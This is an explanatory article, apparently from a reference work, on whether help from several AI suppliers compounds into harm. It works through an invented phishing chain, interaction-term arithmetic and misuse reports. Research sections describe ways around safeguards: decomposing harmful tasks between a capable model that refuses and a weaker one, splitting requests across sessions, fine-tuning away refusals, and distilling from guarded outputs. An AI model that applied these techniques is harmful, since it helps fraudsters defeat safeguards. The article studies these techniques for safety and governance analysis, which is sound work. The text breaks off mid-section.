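# Whether partial help adds up when several AI systems and companies contribute to one harm

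## The parties in a chain of AI assistance

Several companies contribute to most products that use artificial intelligence (AI). One company trains a general-purpose model, or foundation model. Others train it further, build an application around it, connect it to tools or host it, and users then combine the result with other products. Researchers call this series of suppliers and users an AI supply chain or value chain. When someone uses the products of such a chain to cause harm, each supplier may have given only part of the help, often a part that looks harmless by itself. Whether those parts add up, and who should be responsible for the total, are open questions in AI safety, AI governance and liability law.

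### A phishing campaign and its suppliers

Suppose a fraudster tries to get strangers' bank passwords by phishing, which means sending messages in the name of someone the recipient trusts. He writes badly, does not know his victims' language and works alone. A chatbot from a large AI company drafts and translates ordinary-looking customer notices for him. It refuses to write anything openly fraudulent, so for those passages he uses a copy of another company's model that a hobbyist downloaded, fine-tuned until it stopped refusing, and posted online. A writing app polishes the drafts, and a search engine finds background on the people he plans to write to. An agent tool, which is software that uses a model to carry out a task in steps instead of only answering, sends the messages. The writing app runs on a model from the company that makes the chatbot, though the fraudster does not know this.

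AI companies have found similar cases in real life. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to draft phishing emails in several languages and to research what they could automate with DeepSeek, a rival model. OpenAI banned the accounts but could not confirm whether the group later automated anything, or with which model. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes fraud networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that such offenders typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and that some use different models at different points in their work.

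Companies outside AI belong in the chain too. In one dating scam described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), targeted social media advertisements seem to have drawn in much of the audience. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lists scams and fraud among seven areas of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable, not as typical, and all of these reports cover only what a company caught on its own service. They show that offenders combine suppliers, but not how often.

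Counting the fraudster, seven parties take part in the invented case:

| Party | What it contributes | What it can see | What it can still control after release | What it earns money from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the closed foundation model | Drafts and translations, directly and through the writing app | The fraudster's own chats; the app's requests, sorted by user only if the app labels them | Filters, monitoring, changes to the model, closing accounts | Subscriptions and usage fees |
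| Maker of the open-weight model | The abilities that the fine-tuned copy starts from | Nothing of what people do with downloaded copies | Its next release, but no existing copy | Nothing from this download |
| Fine-tuner (the hobbyist) | A version that no longer refuses | At most, how many people download it | The original posting, but no copy of it | Nothing; a commercial fine-tuner would sell the adapted model |
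| Developer of the writing app | Fluent, convincing text | The drafts and the user's account | Log-ins, filters, bans, the choice of model | Subscriptions |
| Search engine | Background on the victims | Searches and clicks | Which results appear | Advertising |
| Maker of the agent tool | Sending, at a scale one person could not manage | The task, the messages and the recipients, if the tool runs on its servers | Permissions, sending limits and suspension, on the same condition | Fees for use |
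| Fraudster | The plan, the choice of victims, the combination of tools | The whole campaign, though not the inside of any product | Whether to go on | The victims' money |

Other firms contribute less directly. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) also lists the providers of computing power and data, the hubs that host models for download and the platforms that distribute finished apps. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) uses four roles: foundation model provider, fine-tuner, integrator (who builds a model into a product) and deployer (who uses the product professionally). One company can hold several of these roles, and the maker of the chatbot might well own the search engine too.

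### What the suppliers can see

Only the fraudster sees the whole campaign, and suppliers of AI products normally have just a partial view. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that each party generally sees and controls only the components it manages, and that typically nobody can observe them all. The parties also know different things. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the firms that adapt a model work closest to where harm occurs but are often smaller and less technically able than its developer, while users know best what they will do with the model but may not know of weaknesses that others found earlier in the chain. Unlike an honest user, who has no reason to hide his plans, the fraudster hides his from every supplier.

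When an app sits between a model and its users, the model's maker deals with the app's developer rather than with each user. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code that represents one end user without revealing their name. OpenAI can then block a single user, whereas without identifiers it acts against the developer's whole organisation. Repeated high-risk requests bring an error and a warning, and if they continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access. The company currently describes blocks on identifiers as a response to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so it is unclear whether they would apply to a phishing campaign.

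Another company may stand between the app and the model's provider. OpenRouter, for example, forwards apps' requests to many models and passes on a scrambled identity for each user where the provider requires one. If an app sends no identifier, all its users share one identity when their requests reach the provider. In the invented case, the maker of the closed model may therefore serve the fraudster both through his own chat account and through the writing app, and be unable to tell that he is the same man.

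The text of a request does not always reveal its purpose. OpenAI places a meaningful share of the abuse it finds in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on context. For that reason, it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than single bad exchanges. Some patterns involve more than one company's systems. OpenAI used Anthropic's published account of one influence operation to link it to an actor whose earlier operation OpenAI had shut down the year before. Neither company could easily have made that link from its own records alone.

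### What they control, and what pays them

A supplier keeps the most control over software that runs on its own servers. The maker of a closed model can keep acting against misuse for as long as people use the model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that looks for misuse, investigates it, bans the accounts and works with colleagues to improve the company's defences. An application developer has fewer ways to intervene but is closer to the user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers require a log-in, filter content, limit what users can enter and, where possible, have a person review outputs before anyone relies on them.

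Agent tools make the parties harder to identify, because an agent may choose its own tools while it works. Neumann and Singh note that it might even search for a suitable service and pick one. The list of suppliers can therefore be incomplete when the task begins, and the agent's maker may not know in advance which other companies will be involved.

Payment follows a different pattern from control. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) explains that when a business fine-tunes a closed model with its maker's help, the maker supplies and earns revenue from both the model and the computing power, while the business contributes specialised data and expertise. The hobbyist in the invented case paid nobody. Commercial weight also affects who can demand changes. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) finds that large business customers can exert notable influence over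 model providers, while providers that bundle their tools can lock smaller developers in. The developer of a small writing app may therefore depend on the provider's safeguards but have little say in them.

### Fine-tuning, safeguards and open release

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset than the original one. It can add abilities or remove refusals, and it typically costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training, according to research that Williams and colleagues cite. Safeguards are measures that prevent or detect harmful use, such as training a model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring, and checking users' identity. Refusal training changes the model itself, so every copy keeps it until someone trains it away. The other measures are part of the service around the model, and a person who runs a downloaded copy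 can leave them out.

The hobbyist could make his copy because the original developer had published the model's weights, the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of release, from models that no outsider can use to models published with their data and code and no restrictions. At the four most restricted levels, the developer keeps the weights and the model counts as closed, even if customers can fine-tune it through the developer's service. At the other three, anyone can download the weights, so the model is open-weight. Most open-weight models are not open source in the usual sense, because their developers don't release the training data and code.

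Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider removal a real barrier to many casual misusers, but a determined person can keep a copy or find one elsewhere. A repair reaches only the people who choose to install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the maker can no longer watch how people use the model or trace misuse to its source, and that a single altered copy can spread to many users. Their account of these drawbacks is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases models openly itself.

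The contrast between closed and open models has limits. A closed model's maker can monitor its own service, but Tse and colleagues say it has only a narrow view of what customers do. They also point out that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and skill to run and fine-tune that misuse of them is likely to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. That barrier does little to stop the fraudster, who needs only a few persuasive paragraphs and can get them from a smaller model. Open release also has large benefits. Outside researchers can examine a model closely, users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and developers can adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect.

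### What counts as facilitation

Facilitation is help that makes another person's harmful act easier, more likely or worse, without being the act itself. Help can count as facilitation whatever the helper knew or wanted. The search engine gave the fraudster the same service as any other visitor, while the hobbyist removed the refusals on purpose, and both facilitated the fraud. What the people or companies involved knew still matters a great deal to their blame and legal duties.

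The fraudster does the harm, because he picks the victims, deceives them and takes their money. The agent tool slightly blurs the line between doing harm and helping someone else do it, since software sends each message. On any ordinary understanding, though, the fraud is still his act and the tool's maker only facilitated it, because he set the goal and supplied the lie. If the agent had started deceiving people on its own while pursuing an innocent goal, there would have been no fraudster, so its maker could not have been helping one.

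Failing to prevent harm is different from facilitating it. Suppose the victim's bank has a fraud desk that overlooks a suspicious transfer. Removing the desk from the story would not leave the fraudster with less help, as removing the writing app would, because the desk never gave him any. A company can also do both. The maker of the closed model facilitated the fraud by translating the notices, and if it also neglected its monitoring, it failed to prevent the fraud as well.

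Some chains cause harm without a wrongdoer. Bengio and colleagues distinguish malfunctions from malicious use, and an invented example from Neumann and Singh fits the first category. An employee tells a workplace support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the result as a mental health crisis, and the company receives a formal report about a passing moment of stress. Several suppliers contributed, but none of them facilitated a harmful act, because nobody set out to do harm.

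A malfunction can still contribute to a crime. Williams et al. and Tse et al. both report that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident. If the hobbyist's copy had lost its refusals this way, it would have been faulty, and the fault would have facilitated a fraud once the fraudster used the copy.

The campaign raises three questions. Do the suppliers together raise the chance of harm by more than the sum of what each would add alone? Who is responsible for the harm when one person intended it and six others helped? And who should guard against it: the companies that train models, the people who modify them, the firms that sell the finished tools, or all of them in some proportion?

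## What it means for help to compound

Contributions from several suppliers compound when together they raise the chance of harm by more than the sum of what each would add alone. Whether that happens depends on how the contributions interact. They may add, so that each raises the chance by the same amount with or without the others. They may multiply, so that each raises it more when the others are present. They may substitute for one another, so that someone who has one gains little from another. Or they may leave the chance unchanged, because the obstacle is a step that none of them helps with.

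The interaction term helps distinguish these cases by comparing the chance of harm, v, in four situations: with both contributions A and B, with only A, with only B, and with neither.

Interaction term = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

The last term corrects for double subtraction, since v(A) and v(B) both include the chance of harm without any help. Epidemiologists use the same formula for people exposed to two causes of disease. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) call a positive result "super-additive", which means the same as compounding, and a negative result "sub-additive".

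| How contributions combine | When it happens | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add | Each opens its own route to harm | 2% | 5% | 7% | 10% | 0 |
| They multiply | Each improves a different necessary step | 3.1% | 5% | 5% | 8% | +1.1 points |
| They replace one another | Either can do the same step | 0% | 60% | 60% | 84% | −36 points |
| They change nothing | Another necessary step always fails | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

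A result of zero can mean either that the contributions add or that they change nothing. The separate effects of A and B show which is true.

### When every step is necessary

Suppose the fraudster in the phishing campaign has to complete five steps with each target: learn something about the victim, write a convincing message, get it delivered, obtain the password, and move the money before the bank notices. If he has a 50 percent chance at each step (an invented figure), and the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, he completes all five with 0.5⁵, or about 3.1 percent, of his targets.

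If one supplier raises one step to 80 percent, the total rises by 1.9 percentage points to 5 percent. Five such gains, each measured alone, sum to 9.4 points. But if five suppliers raise all five steps to 80 percent, the total rises by 29.6 points to 32.8 percent. This joint gain is about three times the sum of the separate gains, and the extra 20.3 points come only from combining the contributions.

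For any two suppliers, the surplus is the product of three numbers: A's improvement to its step, B's improvement to its step, and the chance that the remaining steps succeed. Here that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.125, or 1.1 points, as in the table. The product is positive whenever both suppliers help and the remaining steps have some chance of succeeding. Compounding is therefore the normal result when all steps are necessary and independent, even if no supplier is reckless or knows that the others exist. Real combinations can show a much larger effect. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports a test in which two models together succeeded 42.7 percent of the time, while one alone succeeded at most 3.3 percent of the time and the other never did.

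Testing all ten pairs of suppliers' products would reveal only 11.3 of the 20.3 points of surplus, because the rest appears only when three or more suppliers contribute. How much a supplier adds also depends on the order in which they contribute. Improving a step adds 1.9 points if no one else has helped yet, and 12.3 if the other four already have. So there is no single correct figure for what one supplier added, though the Shapley value offers a compromise by averaging over every possible order.

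### Obstacles, ratios and absolute risk

Suppose the bank's fraud desk is good, and the fraudster gets the money out only 5 percent of the time. None of his AI tools helps with that step. Without help, he succeeds with 0.3 percent of his targets. If the tools raise his chance of success at each of the other four steps from 50 to 80 percent, he succeeds with 2.0 percent, a gain of 1.7 points. If the desk caught every transfer, his suppliers' help with the other steps would gain him nothing.

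An obstacle can also disappear later. If someone raises the chance of completing the last step from 5 to 50 percent, the total rises from 2.0 to 20.5 percent. Without the earlier help, it would have risen only from 0.3 to 3.1 percent. Help that seemed harmless while the obstacle stood then accounts for most of the fraudster's chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, and the explanations behind its estimates often name a narrow bottleneck that, once overcome, would make attackers far more capable. Many of those explanations came from language models playing the part of experts, so they are better as illustrations than as evidence.

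The obstacle case also shows how ratios and absolute risk can lead to different conclusions. The fraudster's chance rises from 0.3 to 2.0 percent, which can accurately be described as a 6.6-fold increase, which sounds alarming, or a gain of 1.7 percentage points, which sounds minor. When suppliers improve all five steps, the ratio is 10.5, not very different from 6.6, but the help produces 296 extra victims per thousand targets, compared with 17 in the obstacle case.

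Ratios can hide compounding entirely. Raising a step from 50 to 80 percent multiplies the total by 1.6 no matter how many other steps have improved, so an analyst looking only at ratios would conclude that the suppliers' contributions don't interact. VanderWeele and Knol give an example from lung cancer data. The risk was 0.11 percent for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone, 0.95 percent with smoking alone and 4.5 percent with both. In absolute terms the two causes compound, with an interaction term of 2.99 points. In ratios they fall short of multiplying. Smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, but both together multiply it by 40.9, about 0.78 of the product of the separate ratios.

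VanderWeele and Knol point out that whenever two causes both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Saying only that two contributions "interact" therefore means very little. They consider absolute differences more relevant to public health decisions, because these show how many people an intervention would save. In the lung cancer data, removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, although the ratios suggest the opposite. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* also treats the absolute scale as more meaningful. The same reasoning applies to fraud, since victims lose money in absolute amounts.

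### Tools that replace one another

Several suppliers may offer help with the same step. Suppose the fraudster has three writing tools, each of which produces a usable message for 60 percent of his targets. If their failures are independent, all three fail on only 6.4 percent of targets (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so he gets a usable message for the other 93.6 percent. If they all fail on the same targets, he stays at 60 percent and the second and third tools add nothing. The tools don't compound in either case, because each additional tool helps only with targets that the others fail on.

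Measurements of language models suggest that the answer is between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models in a test failed on 5.2 percent of the mathematics problems, more than twice the rate that the similarities between pairs of models would predict. No method of choosing among the models' answers could solve those problems. There were only 17 of them, so the exact rate is uncertain.

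Two suppliers can also offer the same tool under different names. In the phishing case, the writing app runs on the chatbot company's model, so the app will tend to fail where the chatbot does. Jones and colleagues argue that a person gains from having several models only if the models have different strengths.

The figure of 93.6 percent also assumes that the fraudster can recognise a good message. If he picks a tool's output at random, he is back at 60 percent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much that ability can matter. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. A refusal is easier to recognise than a wrong answer, and the fraudster can take a refused request to another tool. Companies also decide separately what their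 tools refuse, so refusals may overlap less than errors of knowledge do, but none of these measurements covers refusals.

Murray and colleagues distinguish cases in which an attacker can try every available tool from cases in which he must choose one. If he must choose one of three tools that each work 60 percent of the time, his chance of success is 60 percent, whether or not the tools fail in the same situations. In most real chains, suppliers can replace one another within a step, and their effects multiply across steps.

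### How far the steps depend on one another

The five-step calculation assumed independence, but multiplying probabilities does not always require it. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely each phase of an attack is to succeed if all the earlier phases have succeeded. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the correct result even when the phases affect one another. Mistakes arise when someone measures each phase separately and then multiplies the results.

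Those mistakes can be large. If five steps each work half the time, all five could work together anywhere from never to 50 percent of the time. The 50 percent case occurs when every step succeeds with the same people, perhaps the most trusting ones. If the successes keep overlapping this way, raising one step to 80 percent changes nothing, because the other four still fail with the same half of the targets. Raising all five steps to 80 percent brings the total to 80 percent. Each supplier's help adds nothing alone, but all five suppliers together add 30 points, so dependence between steps can make compounding stronger.

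Most of the evidence on dependence comes from AI agents doing legitimate work. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calculate that an agent with an independent 99 percent chance of getting each step right has less than an even chance of getting all 69 steps of a task right. They treat this only as a baseline. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which explores a constant rate of failure over the length of a task, does the same. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. A wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, and agents solved the task after a first mistake in only 30.5 percent of runs.

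This tends to produce runs that go either well or very badly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Anterola and colleagues report that two models each completed an average of 22 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, but one finished the whole sequence in two of ten runs and the other in six. Ten runs are too few to compare the models precisely, but they show that average progress is a poor measure of complete success.

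If errors spread, help with catching them may be more useful than help with any particular step. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. At each step, an agent has a 3 percent chance of going wrong, and once it has gone wrong, it has a 5 percent chance per step of failing for good. If the agent never recovers, about 10 percent of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25 percent chance of recovering at each step, about 60 percent survive. A fraudster who reads the output between steps can correct some errors himself, so results for agents working alone probably overstate how far errors would spread when he uses one.

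### Retries and hand-overs

The fraudster can retry a step that fails. If he gets three independent tries at each of the five steps, a 50 percent chance per try becomes 87.5 percent per step, and he completes all five 51.3 percent of the time without better tools. If suppliers then raise his chance per try to 80 percent at every step, he succeeds 96.1 percent of the time. This joint gain is 44.8 percentage points, while the gains from improving each step alone add up to 34.3. The contributions still compound, but the joint gain is now only 1.3 times the sum, because steps that already succeed most of the time leave less room for improvement.

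Retrying works only if the user notices the failure and can safely repeat the step. The fraudster can redraft a message as often as he likes before sending it, but he can't withdraw one that has made its recipient suspicious. Software agents face a similar problem. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark called UndoBench, in which agents that tried again when they didn't receive a confirmation carried out the same action twice in 53 percent of trials.

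Each hand-over from one tool to another can also introduce errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses tasks in which every step depends on the last and each agent passes on only a summary of its work. The next agent must reconstruct what the summary left out, so splitting such a task helps only if the hand-over brings new information or abilities. Suppose each of the four hand-overs between the fraudster's five steps succeeds 90 percent of the time. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, his chance of completing all five falls from 32.8 to 21.5 percent. If the tools had raised each step's success rate only from 50 to 54 percent, his chance would be 3.0 percent, slightly below the 3.1 percent he had without them.

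Experiments with teams of agents support this. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. Teams performed up to 80.8 percent better than a single agent on a financial task that divided easily, but up to 70 percent worse on planning tasks in which each step depended on earlier ones. Teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator that checked the work. The losses arose partly because team members had to share the fixed budget. A person who adds another free chatbot doesn't have that limit, but still has to carry information between the tools.

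### More attempts

The calculations so far concern one attempt on one target, but AI can also increase the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from each success. Murray and colleagues split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one tries. They call the factor by which AI raises the chance of success per attempt "efficacy uplift", and the factor by which it raises the number of attempts "volume uplift".

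A supplier can cause a great deal of harm through volume alone. If the fraudster goes from 100 targets to 1,000 while his chance stays at 3.1 percent, his expected victims rise from about 3 to 31. If the automated messages are so clumsy that his chance falls to 1 percent, he still finds 10. Improvements in volume and efficacy also compound with each other:

| | 3.1% chance per target | 32.8% chance per target |
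|---|---|---|
| 100 targets | 3 victims | 33 victims |
| 1,000 targets | 31 victims | 328 victims |

Sending more messages adds 28 victims on its own and making them more convincing adds 30, but doing both adds 325. The agent tool that sends the messages can be responsible for much of that difference without making any of them more convincing.

The two effects are also linked through people's choices. Murray and colleagues note that a higher chance of success may attract more attackers, and that AI may encourage people to attempt attacks they would not have tried before. But according to some of the explanations behind their estimates, more attempts bring a greater risk of detection or require equipment that attackers lack. Across the nine kinds of attack, no single factor consistently drove the increase in risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions,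 but this result is a reason to measure success per attempt and the number of attempts separately.

### The argument that more links mean more risk

It is tempting to reason that every link in a chain adds some risk, so a longer chain must be riskier than a shorter one. That argument depends on four premises, each of which can fail:

1. A longer chain contains more help. This fails when companies merely divide up work that one company could have done. Five firms that each raise one step to 80 percent leave the fraudster at 32.8 percent, exactly where a single firm that raised all five would leave him.
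2. Each new link offers something that the others do not. This fails when tools replace one another, and it fails completely when they all succeed and fail on the same targets.
3. A better step means a better final result. This fails when another step is an absolute obstacle, and it is true but unimportant when the obstacle lets very little through.
4. A new link does no damage elsewhere. This fails when hand-overs lose information or when errors spread from one tool to the next.

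All four premises hold for the five suppliers who each improve a different necessary step, provided that nothing is lost in the hand-overs. In that case the argument understates the danger, because the risk grows by more than the sum of the separate gains. When a premise fails, another link may add little or nothing to the risk, or even make the attempt less likely to succeed.

Extra tools can't lower the risk when a user can judge what each tool gives him and loses nothing by trying it, because he can ignore any that don't help. It doesn't follow that extra tools raise the risk, and the reasoning doesn't apply to a user who mistakes bad help for good.

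The better reply is that another tool can increase the number of attempts. A fourth writing tool that fails wherever the other three do doesn't improve this fraudster's chance with any one victim. But if it is free and easy to use, it may bring in a second fraudster who couldn't have used the other three.

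## Experiments that combine several AI models

In June 2024, Jones and colleagues published figures that can be used to calculate the interaction term for real models. Their work also introduced the claim that individually safe models can be unsafe in combination. The 2025 version, presented at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, has the same main results.

### A capable model that refuses and a weaker one that does not

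The most capable models usually refuse harmful requests, while many open-weight models refuse less often but are less capable. A difficult harmful task may therefore be out of reach with either kind alone. Jones and colleagues tested whether someone could complete such a task by combining the two, using one model for its ability and the other because it refuses less. If so, the capable model could contribute to harm even if its own outputs were harmless and no one bypassed its safeguards.

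Jones and colleagues call a model safe if it fails to complete the harmful task by itself, which is how developers have traditionally tested for safety. They considered calling a model safe if it always refuses to produce harmful content, but found that definition both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because a spell-checker would count as unsafe for correcting harmful text, and too lenient because a powerful new model would count as safe even if its innocent answers enabled a weaker model to do serious damage.

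The study's main experiment involved writing computer code with a deliberate security flaw, which an attacker might slip into a shared project and exploit later. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, wrote 100 programming problems and three possible flaws for each, for 300 items in all. An attempt succeeded if the code did its job and contained the intended flaw. The capable models were Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in ascending order of ability. The weaker ones were Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. OpenAI's GPT-4, which was not being tested, graded all 12,000 outputs.

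Each model also worked alone in two baselines. In the first, it attempted the whole task at once. In the second, it divided the work as the pairs did but completed every part itself. The second baseline is needed to tell whether a pair did better because it had a second model or because it divided the work.

### Strong, weak and no compounding in the same results

The attacker in this experiment is an automated procedure that produces no code without a model. The success rate with neither model is therefore zero, and the interaction term is the pair's success rate minus the sum of the two models' separate rates. For each model, the table below uses the better of the two baselines.

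| Weaker model | Alone | Capable model | Alone | Together | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 42.7% | +39.4 points |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 49.7% | +25.4 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 10.0% | +10.0 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 31.3% | +6.0 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 4.0% | +4.0 points |
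| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | Claude 3 Haiku | 3.0% | 24.3% | −4.0 points |

Llama 2 70B and Opus compound strongly. Mixtral and Opus compound weakly, if at all, since their interaction term is 6.0 points with a standard error of about 3.7 points (treating the errors as independent). Mixtral and Haiku do not compound. Their interaction term is negative but close to the margin of error, and a person who had both models could use Mixtral alone and stay at 25.3 percent. Of the 15 pairs in the experiment, 13 have a positive interaction term, ranging from 1.3 to 39.4 points.

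Refusals explain part of this range. Opus never returned a usable script for the harmful requests, so its score of zero doesn't measure its ability. When Llama 2 70B did every part of the work itself, it returned a script 97 percent of the time but succeeded only 3.3 percent of the time, so it mostly lacked ability, which Opus could supply. Llama 2 13B still refused about 84 percent of the time when it worked with Opus, which left little room for Opus to help. Its refusals were like a step in the five-step example that the other supplier did not improve.

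A model's ability and willingness do not fully explain how much it gains from being combined with Opus. Mistral 7B and Mixtral had nearly the same success rates alone, and both almost never refused, but adding Opus raised Mistral 7B's rate by 25.4 points and Mixtral's by only 6.0.

The measured gain from adding Opus also depends on the baseline. Mixtral succeeded 25.3 percent of the time when it attempted the whole task at once, but only 16.3 percent when it did the parts separately. Adding Opus raises the lower figure by 15.0 points. That comparison isolates the effect of the second model because everything else stays the same. The higher baseline is better for judging how much additional harm the pair makes possible, because an attacker would use whichever method worked best.

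Jones and colleagues ran three further experiments, with results that varied just as much. One combined an image generator that refused to make explicit pictures with a weaker one that did not refuse. Together they succeeded on 14, 30 and 54 percent of the items in three sets, while neither exceeded 4, 2 and 12 percent alone. In another experiment, on 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral and Opus succeeded on 21.5 percent together, compared with 10.8 and 1.5 percent alone. But Haiku and the weaker Mistral 7B succeeded on only 3.8 percent together, less than the 10.8 percent Haiku reached alone.

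The last experiment shows why the second baseline matters. The task was to write social media posts that would lower a simulated user's opinion of a politician. Mistral 7B's success rate rose 20.7 points, from 47.3 to 68.0 percent, when it divided the work, and help from Opus added only 3.7 points more, bringing it to 71.7 percent. When the posts had to affect two users at once, dividing the work added 7.6 points and Opus another 8.4, which fits the suggestion by Jones and colleagues that combining models matters more for harder tasks.

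### What testing one model at a time misses

Jones and colleagues conclude that testing models individually is inadequate. Their results are enough to refute the inference that if two models each fail at a harmful task, a person with access to both will fail too. One clear counterexample is enough, and Llama 2 70B combined with Opus provides it. Mixtral is not a counterexample, because it completes a quarter of the harmful tasks alone and so is not safe by their definition.

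Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument earlier in 2024, writing in *AI safety is not a model property* that safety "has to be much broader than looking at models alone". They made exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, and did not consider tests of single models useless. The figures above don't suggest that such tests are useless either, because researchers need each model's separate score to tell whether two models achieve more together than either could alone.

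Testing combinations also takes much more work. Eight models and one task produced 12,000 outputs to grade, and each new release can be paired with every model already available. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep reassessing a model for as long as people can use it, because a later release by another company can change what the first model makes possible. But they also point out that in a real attack, the capable model's maker receives only the harmless requests.

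### Later experiments with newer models

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on a guarded model's harmless outputs could close about 39 percent of the gap between it and a more capable model on hazardous tasks. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, found that spreading the work over separate sessions, rather than making a single request, raised average success across nine recent models from 18.7 to 37.4 percent, though it made no meaningful difference for some models. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, found that larger models within two families tended to contribute more to harmful tasks, and that outright refusals reduced a model's contribution. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert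 Misuse*, found that GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of a set of harmful questions when asked directly, but up to 50.6 percent when combined with a weak model.

These four experiments support the general claim, but they are not fully independent of each other. Erik Jones also co-wrote the study by Kaunismaa and colleagues. Isak and Dressman, who wanted to show the need for a detector that follows users across sessions, kept each run within one family of models. They expect a mixture of providers to be more effective but did not test one. The main measure that Liao and colleagues use ranks models against each other within the same procedure, so it can't be turned into an interaction term.

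The figures from Brown and colleagues come closest to the original design, but the way the questions were selected makes a finding of compounding more likely. From 4,800 candidates, the researchers kept 50 biology questions that weak models got wrong and well-guarded models refused. This was reasonable because weak models can already answer most existing test questions, which makes those questions useless for measuring what a stronger model adds. But because the set excludes everything a weak model can do alone, it cannot show how often real tasks are beyond a weak model.

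GPT-5's score of 1.3 percent also exaggerates the contrast, because the weak model scored close to chance by guessing on the multiple-choice questions, while a refusal counted as a wrong answer. When Brown and colleagues tried harder to get answers from GPT-5 itself, the best method reached 18.7 percent, still far below the combination's 50.6 percent. A second model helped most where refusals would otherwise have prevented an answer. Among the seven models in the test, the one that answered most readily when asked directly gained only about four points from the combination. On harmless questions that the strong model was willing to answer, dividing the work made the results worse.

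### Fraud and cybercrime

The evidence on fraud is more reassuring. Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested 14 models on romance scams, the impersonation of company executives, and identity theft (*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, 2026). Police and policy experts helped design the scenarios, which covered each stage of a crime from planning to expansion. The researchers ran 20,088 evaluations and scored the responses from one to six on how ready they were for criminal use and on how far they went beyond what a web search would provide.

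Most models rarely gave more than basic help. On readiness for use, 88.5 percent of responses scored two or lower, meaning a refusal or generic information. On information, 67.5 percent scored two or lower, meaning nothing better than basic search results. Only 5.6 percent of responses contained material a criminal could have used immediately.

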